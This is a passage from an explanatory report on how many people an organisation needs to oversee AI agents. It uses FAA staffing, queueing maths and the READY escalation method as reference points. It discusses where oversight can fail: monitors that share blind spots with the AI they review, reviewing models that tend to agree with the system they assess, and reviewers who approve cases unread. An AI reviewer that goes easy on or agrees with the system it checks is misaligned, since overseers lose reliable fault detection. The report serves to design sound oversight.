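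The union, NATCA (2025), rejected this conclusion. It said the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short and called the traditional model the "root cause" of the crisis. The National Academies pointed out that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the model's target, so it would have had a shortage even with a perfect model. But the target may also have been too low. If the joint model is right, the FAA could have met its own target and still been about 2,400 controllers short.

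The National Academies propose to test staffing targets by comparing close calls and other safety data at facilities near their targets with those at facilities well above or below them. An organisation with several AI oversight teams could similarly compare the share of faults each team catches with how close its staffing is to the forecast. If teams with 20% fewer people than the forecast requires catch the same share of faults as fully staffed teams, the forecast is probably too high.

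### Hiring and training more people

When a forecast shows a shortage, an organisation can recruit, have AI do more of the reviewing, or run fewer agents. Those who favour recruitment argue that the work needs qualified people and that an employer who wants it done should pay for enough of them. The National Academies and NATCA take this view of air traffic control, though they disagree about the model.

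Organizations can also fill posts by transferring existing staff. About 30% of the FAA's facilities had been more than 10% below their staffing targets since at least 2010, while another 30% or so were more than 10% above them. A controller who transfers typically needs 1.5 years to requalify, far less than a new recruit needs to qualify. But an average of 218 people a year moved out of the overstaffed facilities, and only 45 of them went to understaffed ones, so the National Academies want larger incentives for such moves. A company might likewise find reviewers in other departments sooner than it could hire them, if it gave those departments a reason to release them.

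The workload of AI oversight can grow faster than new staff can be trained. If the example company's agents doubled their activity every six months at the same escalation rate, the desk would have to grow from 36 employees to 62 after six months and about 108 after a year. Adding people also wouldn't solve the problem of faults that reviewers tend to miss no matter how many of them look.

### Letting AI do most of the reviewing

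The argument for automated review is that people can't read fast enough, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so an imperfect monitor that processes all the material may catch more than careful people would in the tiny fraction they can read.

The published evidence from 2026 is incomplete. Anthropic's figures show how much reading its automated monitors save people, but not how many serious cases the monitors filter out. OpenAI and Anthropic tested monitors on their own past incidents, with mixed results.

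*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, suggests that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. It keeps human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar, actions that affect outsiders, and actions about which the system has low confidence.

The cases left for people are likely to be the slow ones. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the desk's 1,000 daily cases, and the remaining 200 need 15 minutes each, compared with an average of six minutes across all 1,000. Review time then falls from 100 hours a day to 50. With the square-root margin, the company needs 21 employees instead of 36, so an 80% cut in cases reduces staff by about 42%.

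The larger risk is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI it reviews. Reid and colleagues warn of this, and of reviewing models that tend to agree with the system they are assessing. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% do. An organisation can estimate the overlap by having people review a random sample of cases that both monitors cleared, and the forecast should include the staff time this takes.

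### Limiting deployment to what staff can review

An organisation can limit the volume of AI work to what its available staff can oversee, instead of adding capacity. The reasoning is that approval means little if the reviewer has no time to look. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeded that limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Managers would track how long cases wait, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they overrule the system.

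The framework doesn't specify a maximum, but the queueing formula gives one possible answer. If the example company has only 26 employees, it can keep five people on duty. With the square-root margin, they can handle a load of about 3.2, or 770 cases a day. The agents could then take 77,000 actions a day at a 1% escalation rate, 23% fewer than planned, and only about 26,000 at a 3% rate.

Reviewers could meet a limit on waiting times by approving cases without reading them, so Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations also plant faults in the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. The faults can be invented or taken from past near misses. For past cases, someone with plenty of time first decides the right answer, and the organisation then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

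Planting more faults lets a manager estimate the reviewers' catch rate more precisely. If reviewers catch 54% of 50 planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. With 200 faults and the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 47% to 61%. Reviewing 200 faults takes only 20 hours at six minutes each, but reviewers who learn to recognise the planted cases would make the results look too good.

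The objection to a limit is that the agents do less work. The company with 26 employees would lose 23,000 actions a day, which a competitor with looser rules might do instead. Someone outside the team would also have to control the escalation threshold, so that managers couldn't lower the escalation rate to fit the number of staff.

A company can find out how much review a system needs before it deploys it. In the READY method, which Chatrath and colleagues developed at the company Scale AI, the AI system completes a set of test cases and states its confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold go to a person. In the clinical test, one question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half of the 750 cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They calculated reliability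 as follows:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

A system passes only if the lower end of a 95% confidence range reaches the target. One system, GLM-5.2, appeared to reach the 76% target with people reviewing only 10.9% of cases, but they would have had to review 32.0% for it to pass. For 100,000 cases a year, at an assumed 20 minutes per review, that raises the staffing requirement from 2.1 to 6.3 FTE.

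How a system reports its confidence also affects how many staff are needed. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, too few to separate good answers from bad ones, and could pass only if a person reviewed every case. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence identified its mistakes.

READY measures the AI's part of the calculation, but Chatrath and colleagues assumed a 90% success rate for human reviewers because nobody actually reviewed the escalated cases. Suppose a system's answers are accepted in 70% of cases and are right in 80% of those, while reviewers handle the rest. If reviewers succeed 90% of the time, overall reliability is 83%. If they succeed only 60% of the time, it falls to 74%, below the 76% target, and sending them more cases would lower it further. An organisation could measure its own reviewers' success rate by giving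 them cases with known answers, including correct ones, under their normal workload.
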